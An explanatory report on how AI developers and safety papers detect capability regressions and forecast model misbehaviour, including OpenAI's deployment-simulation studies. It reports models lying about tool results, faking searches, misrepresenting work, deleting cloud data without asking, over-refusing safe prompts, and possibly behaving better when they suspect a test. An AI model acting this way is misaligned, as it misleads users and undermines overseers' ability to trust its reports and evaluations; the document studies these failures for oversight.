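The faults that escaped Anthropic's tests needed a rare condition, affected a narrow slice of traffic, or depended on a combination of changes. An average over stored tasks is bad at detecting all of these. If a fault affects only some of the tasks in a suite, then

drop in the average = share of tasks affected × drop on those tasks

Suppose a routing error reduces the success rate from 98% to 78% on 0.8% of requests. If the test suite runs through the same routing system, its average success rate falls by 0.008 × 20 = 0.16 percentage points. To have an 80% chance of detecting that drop, with a 5% chance of a false alarm, a developer would need about 125,000 attempts before the fault and as many after it. If the developer could isolate the misrouted requests, about 38 attempts before and 38 after would be enough.

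When the error affects 16% of requests, the average score falls by 3.2 points, and the developer needs only about 530 attempts on each side of the comparison to detect it. Even a small test suite could have detected a fault of this size at the peak of the August 2025 incident, provided it was running on the production servers during those hours. A suite running on separate, correctly configured servers would not have detected it.

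A test suite can omit rare conditions entirely. Suppose 10% of real sessions sit idle for over an hour, and a bug lowers their success rate by 15 percentage points. The average success rate across all real sessions falls by 1.5 points. If every task in the suite runs from start to finish without a pause, the suite's average does not fall, however many times the developer runs it.

Combinations of changes cause a similar problem because the loss may appear only when all the changes are in place. Even when a developer tests the final combination, averaging scores across evaluations can hide the loss. If the score on one of 20 evaluations falls by three points and the others stay level, the average falls by only 0.15 points.

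Developers can split results by server, hardware, product version or session length to look for faults that occur only under certain conditions. But each split leaves fewer attempts in each group and adds comparisons that could produce false alarms. Splitting also works only if the relevant condition was recorded.

### Similar faults at OpenAI

OpenAI investigated Codex, its programming agent, after public complaints increased around the launch of a new model in September 2025. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo and the Codex team, 2025) reports that neither staff use nor the product's main metrics had given immediate evidence of a problem. OpenAI assigned engineers to spend a week proposing possible causes and testing them one by one. It also moved all employees to the same set-up as outside users and removed more than 60 feature flags, which turn parts of a product on or off.

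The team checked whether the number of users who came back each hour was linked to details of their requests, such as software version, server cluster and hardware. A link would not prove a cause, because users on different hardware may differ in other ways. But separate evaluations on each type of hardware also found slightly worse performance on some older machines, and OpenAI stopped using them.

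Some replies also switched language mid-sentence, which engineers traced to a bug in the software that constrains the model's output. The bug affected less than 0.25% of sessions, so even if it had made all of them fail, the overall success rate would have fallen by less than 0.25 percentage points.

Another cause was a change in how people used Codex. When a conversation nearly fills the context window, Codex summarises it and starts again from the summary, a process called compaction. In evaluations, performance fell with each compaction in a session, and a growing share of sessions used compaction. Average performance could therefore decline even if the model and the software stayed the same. A test suite would not show this decline unless the developer updated its mixture of short and long tasks to match current use.

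Tibo and the team found no single large fault that explained the complaints. They tested recent prompt changes and web search and found no regression in either. They did find real problems that the main metrics had missed, though some users may have been wrong about a general decline.

OpenAI's evaluations also missed ChatGPT's habit of mentioning goblins, though this was a fault of style, not a loss of ability. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar. OpenAI checked for verbal tics and included "goblin" only because a safety researcher had noticed the word and asked to include it. Use of the word had risen by 175% since the launch, but OpenAI did not find the level alarming at the time.

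OpenAI connected the habit with the "Nerdy" personality only after GPT-5.4, when it split production traffic by personality. Staff then compared training responses that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with responses to the same tasks that contained neither word. The reward for the Nerdy personality tended to favour responses with these words in 76.2% of the datasets they examined. OpenAI removed that reward and filtered the training data, but GPT-5.5 had started training before staff found the cause. Employees noticed the habit as soon as they tested GPT-5.5 in Codex, and OpenAI added an instruction to suppress it.

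## What do safety papers report as evidence that capability is intact?

Papers that propose a safety intervention usually claim that the model remains as capable as before. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), for example, reports that removing text about dual-use biology (knowledge with both peaceful and harmful uses) from the training data did not affect models' general capabilities. To support such a claim, researchers usually run a handful of public benchmarks on the model with and without the intervention and compare the average scores.

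### Eight papers and their capability checks

The eight papers in the table below came from searches of recent preprints on safety training, unlearning, steering and filtering. The sample is small and not random, so it can illustrate how researchers check capability but can't show how common each practice is.

Three of the papers change how a model is trained. *Safety Mid-Training* (Zhao, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) adds a stage before post-training in which a model learns to reason about harmful and ordinary requests together. *ShallowDefend* (2026) trains models to resist attacks spread over several turns of conversation, and *ACTR* (2026) aims to make reasoning models safe in many languages.

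Unlearning is meant to remove specific knowledge from a trained model. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) and *Module-Aware Parameter-Efficient Machine Unlearning on Transformers* (2025) test it on WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions about hazardous topics such as biology and cybersecurity.

Steering changes a model's activations, the numbers it computes as it writes, without changing its trained weights. *AlphaSteer* (2025) uses steering to make a model refuse harmful requests, and *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) uses it to try to make a model more honest or compassionate. The last paper, *SFCoT* (2026), describes a filter that checks a model's reasoning as it runs and rewrites or removes risky content.

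| Paper | Intervention | Capability check | Reported effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | Training | Qwen3 models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters; nine benchmarks, at most 300 questions from each | Average score rose at every size |
| *ShallowDefend* | Training | Llama 3.1 8B and a second model; six benchmarks | Scores stayed close to the original model's |
| *ACTR* | Training | Qwen3 8B and Gemma 4 12B; general knowledge and maths in five languages | Average scores rose |
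| *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* | Unlearning | Phi-1.5 and Zephyr-7B; MMLU | A clear trade-off between forgetting and MMLU accuracy across methods |
| *Module-Aware Parameter-Efficient Machine Unlearning* | Unlearning | Zephyr-7B; MMLU | MMLU accuracy fell from 58.5% to 41.5% with one version of the method |
| *AlphaSteer* | Steering | Four benchmarks, including maths | Scores nearly identical to the unsteered model's |
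| *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation* | Steering | Llama 3.3 70B; MMLU, MT-Bench and AlpacaEval | From little change to a 16-point drop on MMLU, or worse at extreme settings |
| *SFCoT* | Filtering | MMLU, GSM8K and MBPP | About 7 points lower on each |

Five of these papers (the paper by Zhao and colleagues, *ShallowDefend*, *ACTR*, *SFCoT* and the *Module-Aware* paper) report capability scores as single percentages with no margin of error. None of the benchmarks in the table tests tool use, and the longest conversations, in MT-Bench, have only two user turns.

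Zhao and colleagues measured false refusals only in an experiment that varied the share of unsafe prompts in the training data. Training on unsafe prompts alone stopped attacks entirely, but false refusals rose sharply and the model became less useful. A mixture with 25% unsafe prompts gave the best balance. In their main comparisons, they report only the attack success rate and an average capability score.

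A method can also look good because the methods it is compared with do badly. The *Module-Aware* paper calls its method strongly competitive with other unlearning methods. The model scored 41.5% on MMLU after unlearning with this method, and 40.8% with the simpler method it builds on. That comparison helps someone choose between unlearning methods, but a developer deciding whether to release the model would care more about the 17 points it lost from its original score.

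Academic researchers and developers may also disagree about how large a loss is acceptable. *SFCoT* calls its 7-point losses a "relatively low cost". On GSM8K, the share of wrong answers rose from 10.2% to 17.3%, so a user would see about 70% more mistakes.

No published survey appears to have counted which capability checks safety papers use. The closest is *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of 445 articles that introduced AI benchmarks and were not mainly about safety interventions. It found that researchers rarely ran statistical tests. Only 16% of the articles used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, according to *EvalSafetyGap* (2026).

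*LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2025) finds that safety papers rarely report uncertainty, and that many defences against jailbreaks are published with capability scores but no test of false refusals. The paper supports these findings with examples rather than a count.

### What the usual benchmarks contain

Some benchmarks and models recur because researchers want to compare their results with those of earlier papers. In unlearning research, for example, *Distinguishable Deletion* (2026) explains that WMDP comes with MMLU as its measure of retained knowledge and Zephyr-7B as a model to test.

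The table below takes the size of MMLU from *ICCU* (2026), the sizes of GSM8K and HumanEval from Sheng and Lu, and the size of MT-Bench from *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues, 2024). *Towards Identification and Intervention of Safety-Critical Parameters in Large Language Models* (2026) describes what the first three benchmarks contain. The last column gives the 95% margin of error for a model that scores 85%.

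| Benchmark | Contents | Size | Margin at 85% |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from elementary maths to law and medicine | About 14,000 questions | 0.6 points |
| GSM8K | Grade-school maths problems that take two to eight steps | 1,319 test problems | 1.9 points |
| HumanEval | Short programming problems, checked by running the code | 164 problems | 5.5 points |
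| MT-Bench | Two-turn conversations, which GPT-4 scores out of ten | 80 conversations | Not a percentage score |
| XSTest | Safe requests that sound dangerous, with unsafe ones for contrast | 250 safe and 200 unsafe prompts | Depends on the refusal rate |

A typical safe prompt in XSTest asks how to stab a balloon to make it pop. Published descriptions of the set's size differ. *When LLM Defenses Backfire* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lists 250 unsafe prompts and 200 safe ones, but its results suggest the reverse. It reports that one defended model accepted 0.5% of the unsafe prompts, which is one prompt out of 200 but not a whole number out of 250.

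### What a benchmark of a given size can detect

For a model that scores *p* on *n* questions, the 95% margin of error is roughly

margin = 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

With *p* = 0.85 and *n* = 14,000, this gives the 0.6 points for MMLU. Running the full benchmark can therefore rule out a large loss of average ability on MMLU-style questions.

The estimate is much less precise for any one subject. MMLU averages about 246 questions per subject, so a subject score of 85% has a margin of error of about 4.5 points. A 20-point loss in one subject of average size would lower the overall score by only 0.35 points, which is within the overall score's margin of error.

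Using fewer questions widens the margin of error. Zhao and colleagues took at most 300 questions from any benchmark, and a score of 85% on 300 questions has a margin of about 4 points. Averaging several benchmarks narrows it. Their main averages cover seven benchmarks and leave out GSM8K and MATH-500, a sensible choice because those two share sources with their training data. An average of 78% over seven sets of 300 questions has a margin of about 1.8 points.

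The benchmarks are precise enough to show that the extra training stage helped. Before any fine-tuning, it raised the average score of each of the three Qwen3 models. The smallest gain was for the 8-billion-parameter model, from 70.3% to 77.1%. After fine-tuning on a balanced mixture, the same model scored 78.1%, while a version fine-tuned on another model's reasoning scored 78.3%, which is too close to tell which of the two is more capable.

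A test of false refusals has a different problem, because a model can refuse none of the safe prompts in the test and still have a false refusal rate above zero. If a model's true refusal rate on prompts like the 250 safe ones in XSTest is *r*, its chance of answering all 250 is (1 − *r*)²⁵⁰. This chance falls to 5% when *r* is about 1.2%, so a result with no refusals rules out only rates above that, with 95% confidence. With one refusal, the limit would be about 1.9%.

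A quick approximation is to divide 3 by the number of prompts. Showing that the refusal rate is below 0.05%, close to what safety classifiers on live products have reached, takes about 6,000 prompts with no refusals. On a product that receives a million harmless requests a day, a rate of 1.2% would mean 12,000 wrongful refusals a day, and 0.05% would mean 500.

These limits apply only to prompts like those in the test. XSTest deliberately uses prompts that might mislead a model, so most defences refuse them more often than ordinary requests. A perfect score on XSTest is therefore encouraging, but it does not give a refusal rate for everyday use. Beyer and colleagues add that several companies have larger and more varied private test sets for false refusals.

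### Side effects that capability scores miss

The way researchers run a benchmark can hide a side effect. Chat models normally receive text in a template, a set of markers that separates the user's messages from the model's replies. *ShallowDefend* scored its six benchmarks as plain text without the template, and acknowledges that this bypasses the part of the safety training tied to the chat format. It reasonably takes the stable scores as confirmation that the model's underlying abilities are intact. But people use the model through the template, so they might still get worse answers than the scores suggest.

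A defence can also preserve capability while causing many false refusals. Zhang and colleagues tested 11 defences against jailbreaks on six open models, measuring accuracy, false refusals and extra tokens used. One defence, which blocks prompts whose wording a language model finds improbable, was among the best at preserving accuracy on complex tasks. But it had very high refusal rates on a set of 1,000 ordinary user requests, a drawback that accuracy scores alone would not have revealed.

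Another defence, Self-Defend, has the model examine a request before answering. With this defence, Google's Gemma 2 9B accepted none of the unsafe prompts in XSTest but fully refused more than half of the safe ones. SmoothLLM, which runs several altered copies of each prompt, needed the most computation. Zhang and colleagues found that the original papers on such defences usually covered only some of these side effects.

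Capability benchmarks do occasionally reveal false refusals. In the *AlphaSteer* experiments, a rival steering method failed every maths problem because its rules misclassified the problems as malicious requests. The effect was large enough to find without a separate refusal test. If the method had refused only 1% of the problems, the drop in score would have been hard to tell from noise.

The effect of steering can depend on what it targets. Steering Llama 3.3 70B towards honesty lowered its MMLU score by 16 points, while steering it towards compassion with the same method largely preserved capability. On this model, the method's test for dishonesty also flagged neutral text, so the method altered answers that needed no correction. Steering towards honesty lowered scores on MT-Bench and AlpacaEval too, but less sharply. A paper that tested only steering towards compassion, or only open-ended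 conversation, could have missed most of the damage.

*Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) concludes that earlier evaluations covered the side effects of steering "only in fragments". It compares 23 methods on two Gemma 2 models using 15 measures, including fluency, knowledge, maths, bias and truthfulness. Any steering method that produced more of the intended behaviour than a well-written prompt also caused greater side effects.

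They also tried prompts in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. The intended effect often carried over, but the side effects tended to get worse, with less fluent and less relevant answers. A method that works on an English benchmark could therefore do more harm to people who write in other languages than the benchmark shows.

### How equal averages hide regressions

Negative flips can go unnoticed even on a very large benchmark if researchers look only at the average. Suppose a model passes 800 of 1,000 tasks before a safety intervention. Afterwards, it fails 40 tasks that it used to pass and passes 40 that it used to fail:

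| | Passes after | Fails after |
|---|---|---|
| Passed before | 760 | 40 |
| Failed before | 40 | 160 |

The model still scores 80%, but it now fails 40, or 5%, of the 800 tasks it used to pass. Adding tasks would not reveal this loss, because the average would be unchanged even with 100,000 tasks in the same proportions.

Dutta and colleagues called such changes "flips" in a study of compressed models. Developers make a model cheaper to run by compressing it, which means storing its numbers less precisely or removing parts of it. Across six ways of storing the numbers less precisely and seven benchmarks, average accuracy fell by at most about 2%, but up to 13.6% of answers flipped between right and wrong. The 13.6% figure counts flips in both directions, and by that measure the example above has a flip rate of 8%.

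The gains and losses cancel out even though an MMLU question has three wrong options and one right one, so a random disturbance should spoil more answers than it fixes. Dutta and colleagues explain that models usually prefer a right answer to the runner-up by a wide margin, but a wrong answer by a narrower one, so wrong answers change more easily. When the researchers compressed Llama 2 70B with one 4-bit method, 5.0% of its right answers on MMLU changed, compared with 13.2% of its wrong ones. A third or more of the changed wrong answers typically became right, which made up for many of the losses.

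Compressed models with many flips also did significantly worse than the originals on MT-Bench, where they had to write full answers in conversation, which suggests that flips are not harmless reshuffling. The multiple-choice scores had not shown this damage. Larger models generally had fewer flips, so the rates in a frontier model may be lower.

Dutta and colleagues argue that researchers should measure how much a compressed model differs from the original as well as how capable it is, because compression aims to imitate the original. A safety intervention has the same aim for harmless requests, although it should change how the model responds to harmful ones. Counting flips on harmless tasks would therefore suit safety papers too, and it needs no extra runs if the researchers have kept each model's answers.

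Later studies found similar changes between successive versions of a model. When Sheng and Lu compared Llama 3 with Llama 3.1, accuracy on GSM8K rose by 4.8 points, but the new version failed 85 of the 1,047 problems the old one had solved. From Qwen 2.5 to Qwen 3, accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, rose by 2.1 points, but the new version missed 29% of the questions the old one had answered correctly.

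Some of those losses are probably noise. *Beyond the Mean* (Cacioli, 2026) separated noise from real change by asking each model 2,000 MMLU-Pro questions ten times each. From Llama 3 to Llama 3.1, average accuracy rose by 1.6 points. The new version was reliably better on 11.0% of the questions and reliably worse on 10.3%. Overall accuracy fell in physics but rose in law, psychology and economics.

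Cacioli then checked what a single run of each Llama version would have shown. It would have flagged 329 questions as changed, but 83 of them, about a quarter, had not reliably changed. It would also have missed 179 of the 425 questions that had, because the chance of a right answer had shifted without changing the model's usual answer. Cacioli found that three runs gave fairly reliable results, so researchers may not need ten.

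A simpler precaution is to run the original model twice and count how many answers flip between runs. *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026), a paper on compression, does this by changing the batch size and the order of the questions. If an intervention flips 5% of answers and a repeat run without it flips 4%, most of the flips are noise.

A paper that publishes each answer also lets readers compare the two models task by task, which is more precise than comparing averages. When both models answer the same *n* questions and the losses and gains are about equal, the 95% margin for the difference in accuracy is about

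1.96 × √(newly failed + newly passed) / *n*

In the example with 1,000 tasks, this is 1.8 points. A reader with only the two averages would have to treat them as independent, which gives a margin of 3.5 points.

An average can hide losses in individual languages, as it does in *ACTR*. On a multilingual version of MMLU, the safety training raised Qwen3 8B's average from 55.11% to 55.45%. Scores rose in Chinese, Korean and Thai but fell in English (from 70.4% to 69.3%) and Japanese (from 60.3% to 59.0%). *ACTR* concludes that the training does not degrade general capabilities.

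If the paper used all of MMLU's questions in each language and the two English scores are independent, chance would produce a gap as large as the English one about one time in 20. The loss may therefore be real, but the paper's table isn't enough to tell. English accuracy on the maths test fell by 0.4 points. The spacing of the scores suggests that the test has 250 problems, so the drop would be a single problem, which is too small to be evidence of a loss.

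Work on flips has continued, mostly outside safety. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (2026) tries to predict the number of flips from changes in the probabilities a model gives its answers. According to *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026), researchers have also measured regressions from preference training using answers that a model newly gets wrong.

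That paper also uses the measure in its method. The researchers teach a model that answers questions about images to decline when the image doesn't contain the answer. They set the threshold for declining by checking how many previously correct answers the model would lose on images held back for this purpose. A paper on refusing harmful requests could set its threshold the same way, using harmless requests that the original model answered well.

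### The case for a small set of benchmarks

Researchers can run a small public test set at little expense and use it to compare a new method with older ones, and anyone with the model can repeat the test. Outsiders can't repeat the private tests that developers run before a launch, so the academic evidence is easier to check, though it is narrower.

Beyer and colleagues also defend small datasets in their critique. Safety experiments take a lot of computing power even with few prompts. One widely used jailbreak method runs the model 256,000 times to attack a single harmful prompt. Small datasets let researchers with limited computing power try more ideas, and they are sufficient when the effect is large. In one study, 50 prompts were enough to show convincingly that adaptive attacks succeed at very high rates.

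Beyer and colleagues cite work in which 100 carefully chosen questions gave a reliable estimate of a model's score on the whole of MMLU. That is good evidence for using a small set to estimate average ability, but such a set would not help to find a regression confined to one subject, because 100 questions spread over 57 subjects is fewer than two per subject.

Scores on different benchmarks also often rise and fall together. *TamperBench* (2026), which studies fine-tuned or tampered-with models, found that four tests of conversation, instruction following, maths and coding each fell together with MMLU-Pro in at least 79% of cases. It concludes that any of them can reasonably stand in for general usefulness, although using several is safer. Two tests of specialist knowledge and MBPP, a set of short programming problems, were weak substitutes on their own. This supports using a small set of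 benchmarks to detect broad damage. A narrow safety intervention might cause narrower damage, which is more likely to be among the cases where the scores don't fall together.

A proof-of-concept paper needs to show that its idea can work and doesn't ruin the model, so testing for broad damage may be enough. A few hundred questions would reveal a drop as large as the 17 points that one unlearning method lost on MMLU. But unchanged scores on the same benchmarks are weak evidence that nobody would notice the intervention.

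Beyer and colleagues suggest that each new safety dataset include a small, fixed subset for quick experiments, and that papers use the full set for their main claims. They see a risk that reviewers will come to accept the subset as sufficient, which would remove the incentive to run the full set.

Testing for false refusals takes less computing power than testing attacks, because each harmless prompt needs only one reply. The model runs once for each token, so at Beyer and colleagues' estimate of 500 tokens per reply, 6,000 replies take about three million runs, roughly as many as the jailbreak method above needs to attack 12 harmful prompts. Researchers would also have to pay for grading, but many academic groups could afford the test. Finding 6,000 harmless prompts that resemble what people ask is harder, and researchers outside the companies would probably have to draw them from public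 collections of chats.

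## How well does replaying old conversations predict a new model's behaviour?

Developers' test suites and academic benchmarks cover only the tasks that someone chose to include. A developer can partly avoid this limit by testing a candidate model on requests that users have already made. In June 2026, OpenAI published one such method, called deployment simulation, and compared the method's forecasts with what happened after release. Deployment simulation uses stored conversations, whereas a shadow deployment handles live requests.

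### From old conversations to a forecast

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe five steps:

1. Pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to and including that message, and delete the rest.
2. Have the candidate write the next reply.
3. Search the new replies automatically for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody is tracking yet.
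4. Add any new kinds to the list, freeze the instructions for the grader (a language model), and grade the replies. The share of replies that show each misbehaviour is the forecast of its rate after release.
5. After release, run the same grader on the new model's real conversations and compare the rates with the forecast.

Suppose a user asked for a cover letter, then for a shorter version, and then complained that the short one had lost a detail. If the software picks the second message, the candidate model receives the first request, the old model's letter and the request to shorten it, but not the complaint. It then writes its own short version. The method generates only one reply per conversation because simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts in early experiments.

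The main study used about 1.3 million conversations from four deployments between August 2025 and March 2026: the "Thinking" versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, which reason before answering. It tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour. Eleven are kinds of disallowed content, such as harassment, and most of the others are forms of deception, such as lying about what a tool returned.

The sample leaves out much professional use. It covers only ChatGPT users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and it excludes Temporary Chats, OpenAI's own staff, ChatGPT Enterprise, the API and Codex. It also excludes conversations with file attachments, such as spreadsheets, because the software could not process them. The forecasts may therefore not hold for people who upload files or for businesses that build products on the models.

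### How accurate the forecasts were

Williams and colleagues first tested whether the simulation could predict the direction of change in how common a misbehaviour was. They compared it with the deliberately difficult prompts in OpenAI's Production Benchmarks, which cover nine categories of disallowed content. Over three releases, the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them (92%), and the difficult prompts did so in seven (54%).

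The simulation was right in all five cases where the two methods differed. If the methods were equally good, this would happen about 3% of the time. Three of the five cases concerned extremism, where none of the models had given an unsafe reply to the difficult prompts, so the prompts predicted no direction, which counted as an error.

The simulation was less reliable when little changed. In five of the other 14 cases, it still predicted a change by a factor of at least 1.5. In four of those five, it predicted a fall, so these errors would mostly have given OpenAI false reassurance.

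Forecasts of the rates themselves were typically wrong by a factor of 1.5, according to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026). If the real rate was 10 in 100,000, a typical forecast would be 15 or 6.7. The results for GPT-5.4 varied a great deal, as these examples show (all rates are per 100,000 replies):

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2's real rate | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4's real rate |
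|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The forecast for lying about tools would have been a valuable warning, because the rate tripled, almost exactly as predicted. The worst forecast was for calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The actual rate was 21 times the forecast. Assuming that GPT-5.4 would match GPT-5.2 would have been wrong by a factor of about three.

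The simulation scored better than that simple assumption in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was no better (p = 0.66, where a value below 0.05 would have counted as evidence of an improvement). The score depends on the probability a forecast assigned to the observed number of cases, so common misbehaviours affect the average most. The simulation's better score on lying about tools almost exactly offset its worse score on fabricated facts, and calculator hacking accounted for most of the remaining deficit.

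The simulation beat the no-change assumption in eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed by at least 1.5 times, but in only three of the other nine. A launch reviewer can't use this to choose between the two forecasts, because nobody knows before release which rates will change that much. But the simulation may be worth running even if it is no more accurate on average, because a reviewer who assumes no change will never be warned of a problem.

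The evidence is also weaker than the word "preregistered" in OpenAI's summary suggests. The team registered forecasts for GPT-5.4 before its release, but then improved the simulator and registered new ones on 20 April 2026, the day before anyone on the team looked at the real rates. It made the forecasts for the earlier models retrospectively. The original GPT-5.4 forecasts did not significantly beat the no-change assumption (p = 0.64) or the difficult prompts (p = 0.13).

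The revised forecasts clearly beat the difficult prompts at first (p = 0.006). Williams and colleagues then found a mistake that had made the difficult prompts look worse than they were, and correcting it raised the p-value to 0.047. Because they corrected it after seeing the results, they say the new figure should not count as confirmation.

Deployment simulation is also meant to find misbehaviour that nobody has listed. Calculator hacking was the only significant new kind the team knew of in ChatGPT during the period. An automated search of simulated GPT-5.1 replies would have found it before release, but the team ran that search afterwards. Finding one fairly common fault is also weak evidence of how many others the search might miss. OpenAI doesn't expect the method to measure anything rarer than one message in 200,000. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations would have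 only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million.

### Where the errors came from

A forecast can be wrong because the simulator differs from the real product, for example if a web search returns different results. Williams and colleagues measured this environment error by using GPT-5.4 to replay its own conversations in the simulator. A perfect simulator would have reproduced the real rates.

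A forecast can also be wrong because people ask the new model different things. To measure this prompt-distribution error, the team ran GPT-5.4 in the same simulator on conversations from GPT-5.2 and then on conversations from GPT-5.4. The two errors multiply:

forecast ÷ real rate = (simulated rate on old prompts ÷ simulated rate on new prompts) × (simulated rate on new prompts ÷ real rate)

Suppose the simulated rate is 12 on old prompts and 10 on new ones, and the real rate is 20. The prompt error is 12/10 = 1.2 and the environment error is 10/20 = 0.5, so the forecast is 1.2 × 0.5 = 0.6 times the real rate. The overestimate from using old prompts partly offsets the underestimate from using a simulator.

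In the study, the simulator caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect simulator, the worst error for GPT-5.4 would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The team suspects the main cause was generating replies with different software from the live product's, a mismatch it has since corrected.

This is encouraging, because engineers can improve a simulator more easily than they can predict what people will ask. But the four deployments were successive versions of one product, released within about seven months. A new tool that changed how people use ChatGPT could make the prompt error much larger.

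Replaying more recent conversations may improve the predictions. The rate of a misbehaviour often varied more from week to week under one model than between one model and the next, which suggests that developers should replay the latest few weeks of traffic rather than a long history. Changes to the system prompt may explain part of the weekly variation.

### Replaying the work of agents

Agents are harder to simulate because their next step depends on files, websites and other things outside the conversation. A developer can't easily recreate all of these as they were. It also can't safely let an untested candidate act on live systems, since the candidate might cause the harm the test is meant to predict.

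OpenAI has another language model simulate the tools' responses. It tested this on about 120,000 coding sessions by its own staff, giving the simulator the original session, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to network services. A judge model then saw a real session and a simulated one and tried to pick the real one. It chose the simulated session 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of these resources and 49.5% of the time when it had all of them, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

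Simulated sessions scored lower on realism in later launches. In its July 2026 system card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI reported that they fooled the judge 42% of the time, and the figure for GPT-6 Astra was 42.6%. These launches used a newer model as the judge, so the lower scores may not mean that the simulator got worse.

OpenAI has used deployment simulation in several launches. The *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) describes a pilot used mainly to check for "potentially concerning regressions" in safety. Seven weeks later, the *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) called the method "still experimental" and warned of sometimes significant biases. OpenAI then changed the simulator so much that the company could not fairly check its GPT-5.5 forecasts against the real rates, so nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether the forecasts are improving.

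Replaying old conversations gave a useful warning about GPT-5.6 Sol. The simulation of internal coding work suggested that Sol would take seriously objectionable actions, such as deleting cloud data without asking, more often than GPT-5.5. Monitoring of real internal use later showed increases of a similar size.

OpenAI then compared GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on the same 54,218 internal coding tasks. Its monitor flagged 34 serious actions by Astra and 73 by Sol. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of the sessions, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic. Astra might therefore have behaved better because it suspected a test. When OpenAI excluded every task on which either model showed such awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol.

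In ordinary chat, replayed conversations are hard to distinguish from real use. When OpenAI asked GPT-5.2 whether conversations were tests, it classified 5.1% of replayed conversations, 5.4% of real ones and nearly 100% of traditional evaluations as tests. A commenter on the forum version of *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* wrote that tool errors and unexpected changes to files lead a model to treat a conversation as a possible test, even in real use.

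### Can outsiders use public conversations?

Only developers have recent private conversations, so Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, tested a public substitute called WildChat. It contains a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024, shared by people in exchange for free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Sheahan and Carroll, who both work at OpenAI, took about 100,000 of these conversations and regenerated the last reply with each of five newer OpenAI models. They then compared the rates of 19 kinds of misbehaviour in the new replies with the rates in production traffic.

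The public conversations predicted real rates only roughly. The correlation between predicted and real rates was 0.65, and 95% of predictions were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. If WildChat gives a rate of 10 in 100,000, the real rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1 to 110 in 100,000. Such an estimate is precise enough to distinguish a common fault from a very rare one, but not to tell whether a fault has doubled.

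Williams and colleagues compared private and public data for GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. Forecasts were off by an average factor of 1.75 with recent private conversations and 2.44 with public ones from WildChat. If the real rate were 20 in 100,000, an error of average size would give a forecast of about 11 or 35 with private data, and about 8 or 49 with WildChat.

In 63.9% of comparisons between two models, replaying WildChat conversations also correctly predicted which would misbehave less, where guessing would give 50%. The replays reproduced calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at about the real rate, although the models in the old conversations did not do this.

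Prediction errors were about 37 times larger in the six categories that Sheahan and Carroll connect most closely with agentic work than in the others. These six are calculator hacking, lying about tools, fabricating facts, concealing uncertainty, misrepresenting finished work and promising to work in the background. A few very large errors probably account for much of the difference, since 95% of all predictions were within a factor of 11 of the actual value.

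WildChat contains little that resembles agentic work. About 67% of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% consisted of a single greeting. The real rates in this comparison came from ChatGPT, which people use far less than Codex for agentic tasks, so the study can't show how badly WildChat would predict the behaviour of a dedicated coding agent.

Outsiders usually can't see a model's private reasoning, which can reveal whether a false statement was deliberate. In the paper by Williams and colleagues, the average error in predicting misaligned behaviour rose from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1 when the grader could not see this reasoning, though the difference could be due to chance. Sheahan and Carroll found that the error grew more in some categories than in others, and roughly tripled for concealed uncertainty.

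One advantage of public conversations is that anyone can use them to compare models from different companies. Sheahan and Carroll gave 10,000 WildChat prompts to 15 models from four companies and had an OpenAI model judge the replies. Anthropic researchers had also ranked 11 of these models with Petri, a tool that generates artificial test conversations, and the two rankings of those 11 were almost identical. But agreement between two tests doesn't show that either predicts how models behave in real use, and only the other companies have the production data needed to check.

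### From misbehaviour to lost ability

Both studies measured misbehaviour, not lost ability, so a model could do well in all 20 categories while giving worse answers. None of the graders is designed to flag honest mistakes in a Portuguese translation, for example. OpenAI says the technique could simulate "any deployment-time model property", which is plausible, but the published error rates do not show how well it would predict the quality of a model's answers.

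To look for capability regressions, a developer would first need graders for quality, because most old requests have no correct answer on file. For code, the developer could run tests. For other work, a grader could compare the old and new models' replies in random order with the models' names hidden, and experts could check a sample of the grader's decisions. The grader could also use the deleted part of the conversation. For example, if the user's next message complained that a total was wrong, the grader could check that total in the new reply.

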